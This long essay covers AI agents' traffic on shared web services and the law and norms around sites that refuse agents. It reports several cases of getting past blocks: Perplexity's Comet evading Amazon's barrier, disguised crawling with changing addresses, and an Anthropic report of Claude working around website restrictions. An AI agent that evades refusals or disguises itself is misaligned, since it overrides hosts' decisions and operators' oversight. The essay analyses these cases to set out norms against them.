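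There is better evidence that agents explain much of GitHub's longer-term growth. By February 2026, GitHub was planning for 30 times its existing scale, up from the tenfold target it had set the previous October. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* connects this to the spread of agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted 110 million pull requests (proposed code changes) in September, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%. These figures imply that agents accounted for more than half of the growth in pull requests over that period.

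Counting commits gives a much lower estimate. In March 2026, about 5% of public commits were labelled as the work of AI tools, according to Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026). Total weekly commits had doubled since September 2025, and labelled commits from Claude Code accounted for only about 8% of that increase. But the count leaves out private projects and any AI-written code people commit under their own names. GitHub later said that a "massive influx of AI-generated code" had required 4 million extra processor cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*.

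Extra load doesn't explain all of GitHub's failures. Three of its five incidents in August involved services near capacity, and the other two began with failures at outside suppliers. In April, a GitHub bug caused incorrect merges in 2,092 pull requests, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports.

### Ostrom's principles on the open web

Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* lists eight features that tended to appear in long-lasting arrangements for sharing fisheries, forests and irrigation water. The table applies the five that matter most here.

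| Principle | How hosts have applied it | How anonymous automated traffic defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Wikimedia and Open VSX treat identified heavy users separately | A client can hide its name or use someone else's |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Crossref sets limits by type of request | The host can judge a request's cost but not its purpose |
| Monitoring | Maven Central shows publishers their usage and warns them | One user with many addresses looks like many small users |
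| Graduated sanctions | Maven Central starts with short blocks and lengthens them | A client that changes its address starts with a clean record |
| A say for users | Maven Central revised its publishing limits after feedback | The host does not know whom to consult |

Anonymity does the most harm to boundaries, monitoring and sanctions, which all depend on clients having a lasting identity. In some of the irrigation systems Ostrom described, the farmer whose turn came next watched the one using the water, so monitoring took almost no extra effort. Users of a registry can't see each other's downloads, so the host has to do all the monitoring.

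Wikimedia comes closest to giving users a real say. Volunteers on any of its wikis can grant an account "bot" status, which exempts it from the new API limits, so people who know what a bot does can decide whether it deserves the exemption. The registries' joint working group gives users less say. Its members run registries, although anyone can write to it with questions or concerns.

### What limits cost small users

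One could argue that hosts should set limits instead of relying on courtesy. Operators can follow a published limit more easily than an unstated expectation, and every host needs some protection against overload. After the GitHub outage, the engineer Alejandro Forero Cuervo argued that the underlying fault was a system that collapsed when demand exceeded capacity. *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his recommendation to reject the least important traffic first and isolate a customer whose traffic causes the overload.

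However, a limit works only if the host can count the right thing. A cap on each network address, like NCBI's, lets a large fleet of agents multiply its allowance by using more addresses. It can also leave small users short. If a registry allows 1,000 downloads an hour from each address, 500 students behind one university address can average only two each. Counting by organisation is fairer, but the host then has to work out which addresses belong to each organisation.

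Use that stays under a rate limit can still be wasteful. An operator that needs 100 libraries and downloads them 1,000 times a day is wasting the registry's money even if the limit is 200,000 downloads. Fox, writing for Sonatype, calls rate limiting "an emergency brake" and warns that without better incentives, people only learn from it where the limits are.

Mistakes in setting limits hurt small users. In March 2026 a Wikimedia volunteer who had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years reported that two editing tools had stopped working for them. Kinzler (2026), an engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, replied that the foundation did not want to break such tools but could not distinguish them from commercial scrapers. The remedy was to have users log in or to run the tools on Wikimedia's servers, and either could mean more work for the volunteers who maintain the tools. Wikimedia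 Phabricator (2026) also records a bot that ran into limits because its name did not include an email or web address.

Publishers face similar burdens. An open-source project that releases versions for many kinds of computers can exceed Maven Central's limits and have to ask for an exemption. A one-person company may need to pay to publish a single library for its product. These limits may still be necessary, but when heavy users show no restraint, hosts set them lower and check more people, so volunteers and small companies spend time justifying their use.

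### What a heavy user owes

Operators should first stop downloading the same packages repeatedly. The Python Software Foundation lists caching first among ways to help, and says it usually takes about six lines of configuration. An agent's cache must be stored outside the temporary virtual machine, or it will be lost when the task ends. A company with many builds can use a *repository manager*, a server that downloads each package once and shares copies within the company. The company should also check for withdrawn versions, since a cache can keep serving a malicious package after the registry has removed it.

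Companies that sell coding agents should build this into their products. If every customer's agent starts with an empty cache by default, few customers will notice, but the registry will receive the traffic from all of them. The foundation found that correcting one widely used build tool helped more than anything it could do on its own servers.

A *mirror* is a copy of a whole collection. PyPI holds about 100 terabytes of packages and sends out around 10 petabytes a day, so one full copy is about 1% of a day's traffic. That is reasonable for a large cloud provider serving thousands of customers from it, but a company that uses 2,000 packages should cache only those. Operators that want text for a search index or a training collection should look for bulk files instead of crawling. Willison (2025) writes that there is "really no excuse" for crawling Wikipedia when it offers so many bulk files.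 These can be wasteful too if an agent downloads them again for every task. Maven Central offers small updates to its index so clients don't have to fetch the whole index each time.

A heavy user should also identify itself with a stable name and a contact address that someone reads. All its agents should use that name, including those on rented cloud servers. The operator should contact the host before a large increase in use. Identification lets the host raise limits for known clients without raising them for everyone.

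An operator should pay when its use is still far above that of ordinary users after it has cut waste, or when its business depends on the service. Wikimedia asks heavy commercial users to buy access through Wikimedia Enterprise, and PyPI offers paid organisation accounts and is preparing service agreements. *Mining the commons* argues that without such payments, readers who donate to Wikipedia subsidise AI companies. Where a host has no price list, the operator can offer a share of the running costs, such as $100,000 a year if it causes about 2% of the load on a service that costs $5 million a year. The host should help estimate the load, because request counts can be misleading. The operator should still set up its cache first, since caching can reduce the load the same day, while it may take months for a donation to result in new servers or another engineer.

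## What to do when a site refuses an agent

A client that hits a rate limit can continue more slowly, but some hosts refuse an agent entirely. They disallow it in robots.txt, return a 403, demand proof that the visitor is human, or write to the operator. In the United States, hosts have tried to enforce these refusals mainly through trespass law, computer-access statutes and contract law, but courts have given them less than they wanted.

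### When a refusal binds

In 1999 Bidder's Edge, a site that let people search several auction sites at once, was sending eBay about 100,000 requests a day. eBay was willing to license searches that a Bidder's Edge user had just asked for, but Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the site and keep its own database. When talks failed, eBay blocked the crawler's network addresses, and Bidder's Edge kept crawling through proxies.

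In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay's site. The judge treated the crawling as *trespass to chattels*, an old legal claim for interfering with someone's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. The crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, and eBay did not show that it had slowed the site. But the judge reasoned that if one company could do this, others would copy it, until eBay's customers could no longer get through. Thirty crawlers of that size would add almost half as much traffic as all of eBay's other visitors.

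The California Supreme Court narrowed this idea in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had emailed criticism of the company to tens of thousands of its staff and had got around its attempts to block the messages. The court found no trespass because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor slowed them down, and the time staff lost reading them did not count as harm to the computers. A host that relies on trespass therefore has to show harm to its system or a real threat of it. Pattison and colleagues note that such claims remain rare because this harm is hard to prove.

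Hosts turned instead to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986. To sue under the provision used in these cases, a host must show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond their authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The same wording also defines a crime, so courts are wary of reading it broadly.

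In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when he looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was allowed into the database, and the law does not cover bad reasons for using it. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down.

LinkedIn sent a letter telling hiQ Labs, a company that analysed the public profiles of other firms' employees, to stop copying those profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that copying pages open to the public probably does not count as access without authorization, even after such a letter. But the trial court then found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because it had used fake profiles, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The case ended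 with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

A site's terms of use have limits too. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Meta sued Bright Data for collecting public data from Facebook and Instagram. The judge ruled for Bright Data because Meta's terms covered people using their accounts and did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out.

Hosts seemed to have a stronger legal position when accounts were password-protected. Power Ventures ran a site where people could manage several social networks together. Its users had given it permission to use their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power continued from other addresses. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the CFAA, ruling that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had refused. That ruling was the main precedent when a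 case about a shopping agent reached the same court ten years later.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop for the user while logged in to their account. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop using AI agents in its store about a year before the dispute became public. Perplexity agreed, then started again with Comet. According to PPC Land, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it.

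Much of the dispute was about whether Comet should send a user-agent string showing when its Assistant was active. Amazon wanted it to, and Perplexity declined. The string would have let Amazon block the Assistant while still serving people who used Comet themselves. In a letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and putting customers' data at risk. It also complained that the Assistant gave customers worse service, for example by not offering to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that Perplexity called the demand "a threat to all internet users" in a public reply.

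Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy data it had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on March 17, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

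At the appeal hearing, the judges struggled to find the right comparison. Stockopedia reports that one of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. On that view, Perplexity would have been in much the same position as Power Ventures.

The court took a different view on August 4, 2026. It first found that Perplexity's computers did not communicate with Amazon's. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the user's browser loads a page from Amazon. The Assistant then sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do next on it. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon.

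Amazon argued that Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's computers, since Perplexity's servers chose the steps. The court held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to gaining entry. It also ruled out the Assistant itself as the one who entered, because the CFAA applies to people and companies and "however advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool", which left only the user.

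The court supported this reading with the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, customers who asked it to shop for them might have helped commit a crime, and the court thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that. The California claim failed for the same reason. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since customers who got a worse shopping experience would probably blame the agent they had chosen. An injunction would also have limited consumer choice.

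The Knight First Amendment Institute called the result a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study platforms, and the digital rights group EFF considered it correct both legally and technically. The technical description is accurate, but the legal distinction between requests from a customer's laptop and requests from an AI company's data centre doesn't reflect the burden on the host, because Amazon's servers do the same work for both.

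### What the ruling left open

The decision was a ruling on a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only who would probably win on the evidence so far, which is much less than some headlines suggested. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The court wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left claims such as trespass open.

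The result could also depend on the agent's design. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that agents that don't send their requests through the user's computer carry more risk. Many agents work this way. User-triggered fetchers usually load pages from the AI company's servers, and Meta's Muse runs in the cloud.

Users may be worse off than before. A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service, which its customers have accepted. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) thinks the court replaced a bad precedent with a better one. But in a comment on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what legal position users are in if they are the ones who access the site. A shop could sue them or, much more easily, close their accounts. Pattison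 and colleagues mention that a senior manager at X has already threatened to ban people who try to automate access to that site.

Goldman also describes a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. On Goldman's reading, RMG also helped the brokers hide by relaying their requests through its own addresses. The case suggests that a company whose customers run the software can still lose on other grounds.

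On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before the filing. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse.

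Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. The notice is a good example of a clear refusal because it addresses the person who can act on it, gives the reason, and makes the host's wishes clear to any agent that reads it.

### Reddit, Google and a European contrast

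Some hosts are suing under a different law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that sell scraping services, alleging that they had taken its users' posts from Google's search results instead of from Reddit itself. As a test, Reddit had published a post that only Google's crawler could reach, and it says the text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. In December 2025 Google sued one of the three scraping companies, SerpApi, under the same law for getting around a system that keeps bots out of its search results.

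If courts accept this theory, bypassing a barrier could be unlawful even on public pages, where *hiQ* is of little help to hosts. Reddit's June 2025 suit against Anthropic relies mainly on contract and trespass. It alleges that Anthropic's bots visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputes the allegation.

European law gives some refusals more weight. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. So a line in a file that is only a request in the United States can determine whether copying a work for AI training is legal in Europe.

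The directive does not settle what a shopping agent may do, but an earlier case comes close. PR Aviation, a Dutch company, collected flight prices from Ryanair's website so that people could compare them. To see the prices, visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned such collection. In 2015 the EU's highest court held that the database directive does not stop an owner from restricting the use of a database by contract if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects it. Oddly, such an owner can impose tighter terms than the owner of a protected database, whose lawful users have some rights that no contract can remove.

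### The case for letting the user's agent in

An agent can obey the law and still be inconsiderate, and some considerate conduct breaks a site's terms. Pattison and colleagues, who wrote before the August ruling, make the fullest argument that hosts should usually let agents in. They base it on three principles.

The first is *delegation*, under which a user's right to use a service extends to their agent. One objection is that hosts can forbid customers from sharing an account with a friend. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for an account, whereas an agent would never have been a customer. They compare choosing an agent to choosing a browser, which a site should not dictate.

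*Transparency* requires hosts to disclose which agents they block and why, and agents to identify themselves and show that someone has authorized them. If a person could visit the site anonymously, the agent does not have to name the person it acts for. Perplexity did not meet the transparency requirement when it refused to label the Assistant, even though the court sided with the company.

*Proportional restriction* allows only limits that prevent a concrete harm by the mildest means and do not do more harm than good. A site may restrict agents to manage server load, prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy or preserve a space meant for people, such as a support group, but not to lock in customers or favour its own agent.

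### What hosts reply

Hosts can accept much of this and still object to the load. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. They reply that training crawlers, which their principles do not protect, cause most of the load. At the 2025 peak, these crawlers sent up to 32 times as much traffic as agents working for users. This reply addresses today's total traffic, but not the load sites will face when most visitors use agents.

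Lost advertising revenue is harder to dismiss. Suppose a site earns $10 in advertising for every 1,000 pages people view and pays $1 to serve them. Someone who reads five pages brings in 5 cents and costs half a cent. An agent that loads 100 pages for the same person costs 10 cents and brings in nothing. Pattison and colleagues answer that the law already lets people use ad blockers, and that a host should not ban agents to preserve one way of making money. They suggest agents could make small payments for content instead. Until such payments are common, a small publisher loses money on each of these visits and has few other ways to recover it.

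Unlike a news site, Amazon earns money when an agent buys something from it. SiliconANGLE suggests that Amazon's real reason for objecting may be the tens of billions of dollars it could lose in advertising, and notes that Amazon has its own shopping assistant. Refusing agents can therefore be a way to keep out rivals, even though it can be a reasonable defence for other hosts.

Hosts also claim a right to set their own terms. Amazon told Bloomberg that delivery apps respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part, and that shopping agents should do the same. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that US antitrust law generally imposes no duty to help competitors, and they want legislators to change the rules for agents. They point out that the law has long protected screen readers, which also change how a person uses a site without the owner's permission.

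The comparison with delivery apps works when dealing with a particular shop is part of the operator's business, for example because it lists the shop's products. It is weaker when one customer asks a general-purpose agent to reorder printer ink. Proportional restriction, however, is a lot to expect of a volunteer who runs a forum in the evenings. The volunteer can block every agent in a minute, but would have to analyze logs and run tests to find the mildest rule that works. It would be fairer to expect detailed reasons from a large platform than from someone whose server has just failed.

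### Is the agent only the user's browser?

Both the court's ruling and the delegation argument rely heavily on this comparison. It fits some tasks very well. If a user asks an agent to open their Amazon account and reorder a particular kettle, the agent loads roughly the pages the user would have loaded. The user chose the site and the product, and would have visited the site without an agent.

Suppose the user asks instead for the best kettle under $50. The agent might open 200 pages at ten shops, though the user would have looked at perhaps ten pages before giving up. The user is allowed to open any of the 200 pages, so each fetch on its own looks like something a browser could do. But hosts don't plan for people who open 200 pages to buy one kettle. They rely on visitors getting tired, so they don't need to set a limit in their terms.

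Pattison and colleagues say an agent should face limits that would also constrain its user. If those limits include a person's time and patience, the delegation argument justifies letting the agent in but not the extra traffic it creates. An operator that relies on this argument should keep its agents to about the number of pages a person would open, or get the host's permission to open more.

The comparison is weaker still for user-triggered fetchers that choose their own pages. Modern Retail (2025) reports that Amazon began refusing ChatGPT-User in November 2025, and that this fetcher and OpenAI's search crawler help answer about 50 million shopping queries a day. A service that large has its own relationship with the shops it reads, regardless of what each user intended.

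The ruling leaves open who is responsible for the combined load of many users' agents. If the user is the one who accesses a site, then 10,000 people with the same agent are 10,000 separate visitors, and no single one harms the server. The judge in *eBay* avoided this problem by asking what would happen if others did the same, but that case had a single company to hold responsible. In a trespass case, a court could still hold the agent's operator responsible for the combined load, since the Ninth Circuit did not rule that out.

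### Disguises and default blocks

In August 2025, Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of crawling under a false identity. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had listed, with robots.txt files that refused all bots. When it asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers described their contents. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived from a client that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept changing its network address. It estimated this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

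Perplexity replied that its software fetches pages when users ask questions, which it does not consider crawling. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken BrowserBase's traffic for Perplexity's. BrowserBase rents out automated browsers, and Perplexity said it used the service for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

Both replies have some merit. Cloudflare's staff triggered the fetches by asking about the test sites, and it is debatable whether robots.txt covers user-triggered fetches. If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare's estimate is also far too high. But neither reply explains why a fetcher acting openly for a user would need to look like someone else's browser after a block. Cloudflare sells bot protection, so it had an interest in the story, but anyone with a new domain could repeat its test.

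Cloudflare's default block on pages with advertising, set to start on September 15, 2026, will make refusals more common on newly added sites. Some owners will want the block, and others will never learn that their sites refuse agents. An agent cannot tell these cases apart, so it should stop in both. Its operator has more reason to ask the owner for access when the block is a default, since the owner may well agree.

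On June 29, 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. Pattison and colleagues consider it very close to their proposals to stop large platforms from shutting out other companies' agents to favour their own. A discussion draft has no legal effect, so for now hosts may refuse agents for almost any reason.

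### Lawful and considerate conduct

The table compares US law, mainly as it applies in the Ninth Circuit, with what a considerate operator would do.

| What the agent does | Legal position | Is it considerate? |
|---|---|---|
| Shops in a user's account from the user's own computer after the shop has refused agents | Probably not a CFAA violation by the operator on facts like Perplexity's, but contract and other claims remain open | No |
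| Does the same from the operator's cloud | Less certain, with a higher risk under the CFAA | No |
| Changes its name or address to get past a block on public pages | A CFAA claim is doubtful, but copyright law may forbid bypassing the barrier | No |
| Loads thousands of public pages from a small site that has set no rules | Probably lawful unless it harms the server or threatens to | No |
| Reads one page aloud to a blind user on a site whose terms ban all automation | May breach the terms | Yes, unless the host has a specific reason to object |

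The last two rows show why an operator cannot leave these decisions to its lawyers alone. In the first of these, the agent imposes a burden that no rule forbids. In the second, it breaks a rule but adds no more load than an ordinary visitor, and the user may have no other way to read the page.

### A procedure for a blocked agent

Models do not reliably stop when a site refuses them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported cases, from evaluations and its own use, in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. In most of them, Claude had met a restriction and found a way around it. An agent that has learned to finish tasks may treat a refusal as an obstacle, like a broken link. Operators therefore need to give the agent a procedure for handling refusals, and to build as much of that procedure as possible into the software around the model.

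1. Stop. The agent should send no more requests for what the host has refused. It should not change its name, address or browser settings, or hand the job to a sub-agent. The software should also pass the refusal to the operator's other agents.
2. Report to the user. The agent should explain how the host refused and what remains undone. If the site's terms forbid agents, it should warn the user that carrying on could cost them their account.
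3. Look for a route the host permits. This could be an API, a bulk file, a phone number, or the user opening the page in person. The agent can also use a different source that offers the same information in its own right.
4. Ask. If the task matters and no permitted route exists, the operator can write to the host, as it would before a large job. The refusal stands until the host says otherwise.

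In the kettle example, one shop shows a notice refusing agents after the agent has put a kettle in the basket. The agent leaves the checkout and gives the user the shop's name, the last price it saw and a link. It can offer to look at shops that accept agents, or to check the manufacturer's site for the specifications. The user can still buy the kettle from the first shop by hand in a minute or two.

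Some apparent alternatives are ways around the refusal. An agent that reads a blocked page through a scraping service or in another site's search results still takes the material from a host that refused it, which Reddit complains about. Asking the user to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and then letting the agent continue, defeats the puzzle's purpose. The user can solve it and continue without the agent. If the host admits agents once their user has confirmed a purchase, the agent can continue after the user does so.

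A block may be a mistake, such as when a security service misidentifies a known agent as a scraper. The agent should still follow the same procedure as for a deliberate block, because only its own judgment suggests that the host would welcome it. The operator can report the error and, if the host's software supports it, provide a signed identity that is hard to fake.

There can be good reasons to defy a refusal. A journalist may want to know whether a shop shows different prices to different people, and the shop is unlikely to give permission. But a person should make that decision, after taking legal advice and accepting responsibility for it, and should make only as many requests as the investigation needs. An agent sent to buy a kettle has no such reason and should not invent one for its user.

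## Writing the norms as rules an agent can follow

An operator can put the procedure for refusals in the agent's prompt or in the software that handles its requests. The agent may not follow the prompt, but the software can block the agent's next request. The placement of a norm therefore matters as well as its wording, and there are four places to put one.

| Place | Who writes it | What it can enforce | Where it falls short |
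|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance to the model | The developer, meaning the company that trains the model | Nothing for certain, but it reaches every copy and can cover cases nobody foresaw | One copy cannot see what the others are doing |
| Software between the agent and the network | The operator | Limits on anything it can count, across the operator's whole fleet | It cannot judge a user's need, and it does not bind other operators |
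| A file on the host's site | The host | Nothing by itself, though the server can refuse whatever it can detect | The host cannot see why a client wants a page or what happens to it later |
| An agreement, such as a standard, a contract or a law | Many parties | Penalties that a single host could not impose | It can take years to reach, and someone still has to detect breaches |

In the library example, the operator's software can hold 20 agents to two searches a second, but only the model can detect from the conversation that a user is about to leave the house. Only the library knows how much traffic its server can handle. Without a shared standard, each operator's software would have no reliable way to find where the library had published that figure.

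Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share, from a single organisation that runs every agent to the open internet, where nobody is in charge. With each step towards the open internet, the deploying organisation has less say over the available controls. For an agent visiting public websites, the operator's own software is therefore the most dependable of the four places, because the operator can change it without anyone else's agreement.

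### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, included preventing serious harm to users "or others" among its goals. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises. One value, minimising harm, includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Another, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. An agent that visits a volunteer-run forum affects the volunteer who runs it, so a model trained on these values has a reason to send requests slowly there even if nobody has told it to.

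The Spec also contains a chain of command. OpenAI sets boundaries, the companies that build products on the model direct it within those boundaries, and users direct it within the limits set by both. A host has no place in this chain, so a notice on a website does not have the force of an instruction. The model has to treat it as information about what someone affected by its actions wants, and weigh it against what the user asked for.

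Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should act as a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would in its position. Its listed standards include not harming third parties on behalf of the people Claude works for.

Values like these give a model general guidance but no numerical limits. An agent that cares about not overloading a library's server still needs to know whether the server can handle one search a second or ten, and the operator or the host has to supply that figure.

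### Four proposals for hosts

Three 2026 papers each propose a file that would let hosts state more than robots.txt allows, and an IETF working group is writing a fourth format.

In January, Marro and colleagues proposed *agent-permissions.json*, a file in which a website's host sets rules for what agents do on a page. Each rule allows or forbids an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, on a particular part of the page. The host can add a rate limit, a cap on simultaneous actions, a time of day, or a requirement that a person confirm the action. The program that drives the agent's browser checks the rules before each action, so a forbidden click never reaches the site. For norms that don't fit this format, the host writes sentences with words such as MUST or MUST NOT, which the model has to interpret. In one example, agents must add "_bot" to the username of any account they create.

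One sample rule lets agents click "Post" ten times an hour, but does not specify whether that limit applies to each agent or to all of an operator's agents combined. Marro and colleagues have written software that reads and generates these files, but they don't name any site that has adopted them. They expect the most interest from shops, public services and other sites that don't depend on advertising.

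*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, June 2026) proposes *agents.txt*, a file that sorts visitors into classes. In the sample file, an agent working for an ordinary user may read 100,000 tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process), a subscriber's agent may read without limit, and a training crawler needs a licence. At 2,000 tokens a page, the first agent can read 50 pages a day. AI companies already bill by the token, but tokens are a poor measure of the burden on a host. A database search that returns three lines uses few tokens but may be more work for the server than sending a long article.

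Under this proposal, agents would declare their name, purpose and expected use in the headers of each request. Bandara and colleagues argue that agents.txt would not be an honour system, because the server could automatically apply the rules for the declared purpose. But the server would still have to trust the agent to state its purpose truthfully, and a malicious bot is unlikely to choose the sample file's class for malicious bots. The proposed signatures would prove who sent a request, but they would not verify its purpose.

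In September, Chowdhury proposed *terms.txt*, a file that sets terms for each part of a site and each purpose. In the sample file, a search engine may read articles for free, while a training crawler pays $0.002 a request. Training crawlers may not read the premium section, and a user's agent pays $0.01 a request there. An agent that loads 100 premium pages to answer one question would owe $1, which gives its operator a reason to load fewer.

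A client that wants anything beyond the public pages signs its request, including its stated purpose. It uses Web Bot Auth, a method of proving which operator sent a request. An IETF working group adopted the method as a draft in September 2026. The host returns a signed receipt. Because every signature identifies the operator, the host could set one rate limit for a whole fleet, however many addresses it uses, although terms.txt has no field for a rate. A subscriber's agent can also prove it has access without revealing the subscriber's name.

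Chowdhury separates what such a system can enforce from what it cannot. Before sending a page, the server can check the client's identity, permission and payment. Afterwards, the host can compare what the operator declared with what it did, for example by checking whether a client that claimed to be a search engine sent any visitors. Only a contract can govern what a model learns from the page. In a test on a single machine, the checks added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to each request, so processing time is unlikely to stop hosts from adopting the system. The system has not yet handled real traffic, and it depends on operators agreeing to sign.

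The IETF's AI Preferences group deals only with what happens to content after a client has fetched it. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three uses: training a generative model, giving content to such a model as input ("AI use"), and search. A host can allow or disallow each one, as in this line:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

This host disallows training, allows search and leaves its preference on AI use unknown. If two statements about the same content conflict, the more restrictive one applies by default. Keller and Thomson let recipients decide whether to follow these preferences.

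The group is behind schedule. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* gives August 2026 as the target date for the vocabulary and for a second draft on attaching preferences to content. An earlier call for final comments produced no consensus, and by March the chairs were cutting back the disputed terms, according to an IETF meeting summary. The August version of the vocabulary, also by Keller and Thomson, covered only training and search. Their September draft added AI use but still does not represent a consensus.

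The new category excludes material that the user provides directly. People on the IETF mailing list have been discussing what "directly" means since the end of August, and the draft leaves open whether giving an agent a web address counts. This dispute closely resembles the one over whether robots.txt covers user-triggered fetchers. In early November the group was still collecting unresolved issues for a meeting in San Francisco, and its chair was polling members about another meeting in February 2027.

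| Format | Rate | Purpose | Identity | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-permissions.json | Yes, for each action | Only in sentences the model interprets | Only in such sentences | No | Working software, no named adopters |
| agents.txt | Yes, in tokens a day | Yes, by class of agent | Yes, in signed headers | Proposed, but not in the sample file | Proposal |
| terms.txt | No | Yes, for each part of a site | Yes, in signed requests | Yes, per request | Prototype |
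| AI preferences | No | Yes, for three uses | No | No | IETF draft without consensus |

None of the four has a specific field for retries, unused bookings or how one operator's agents share a limit. A host could put such norms in agent-permissions.json, but only as sentences for the model to interpret.

More files also give hosts more chances to contradict themselves. Chowdhury cites an audit of 14,000 web domains used in AI training datasets, which found that the domains' robots.txt files often conflicted with their terms of service. An agent that finds conflicting instructions should follow the stricter one until its operator can ask the host.

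### Turning a norm into a clause

Two people could disagree about whether an agent followed the rule "Back off when asked." One may accept a pause of 30 seconds, while the other expects the whole fleet to stop for the day. A more precise rule would be: "After a 429 with a Retry-After of t seconds, no agent of this operator contacts that host for t seconds." Anyone with the operator's log can check this by looking for requests sent during that period.

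The clause still needs a *scope* that defines which addresses count as "that host" and whether sub-agents and rented browsers count as the operator's agents. It also needs *exceptions*. If the host's documentation ties the limit to one account, only the agents using that account have to stop. The clause also should not count requests as a breach if they are sent before word of the refusal has had time to spread. If it takes two seconds to reach every data centre, a fleet sending eight requests a second will send about 16 more before it stops.

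The *evidence* for this clause is a log showing when the refusal arrived and when each later request left. The *remedy* is what the operator does after a breach, such as halving the fleet's limit for that host for a week while looking for the program that bypassed the limiter.

The table does the same for four other norms.

| Norm | Clause | Scope | Exception | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
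| Take a fair share | If a host publishes no limit, the fleet sends it at most two requests a second | All addresses on the same servers, and all sub-agents | The host agrees to more, or the operator records why it can handle more | Requests to each host in each second | Slow down, and tell the host if its service suffered |
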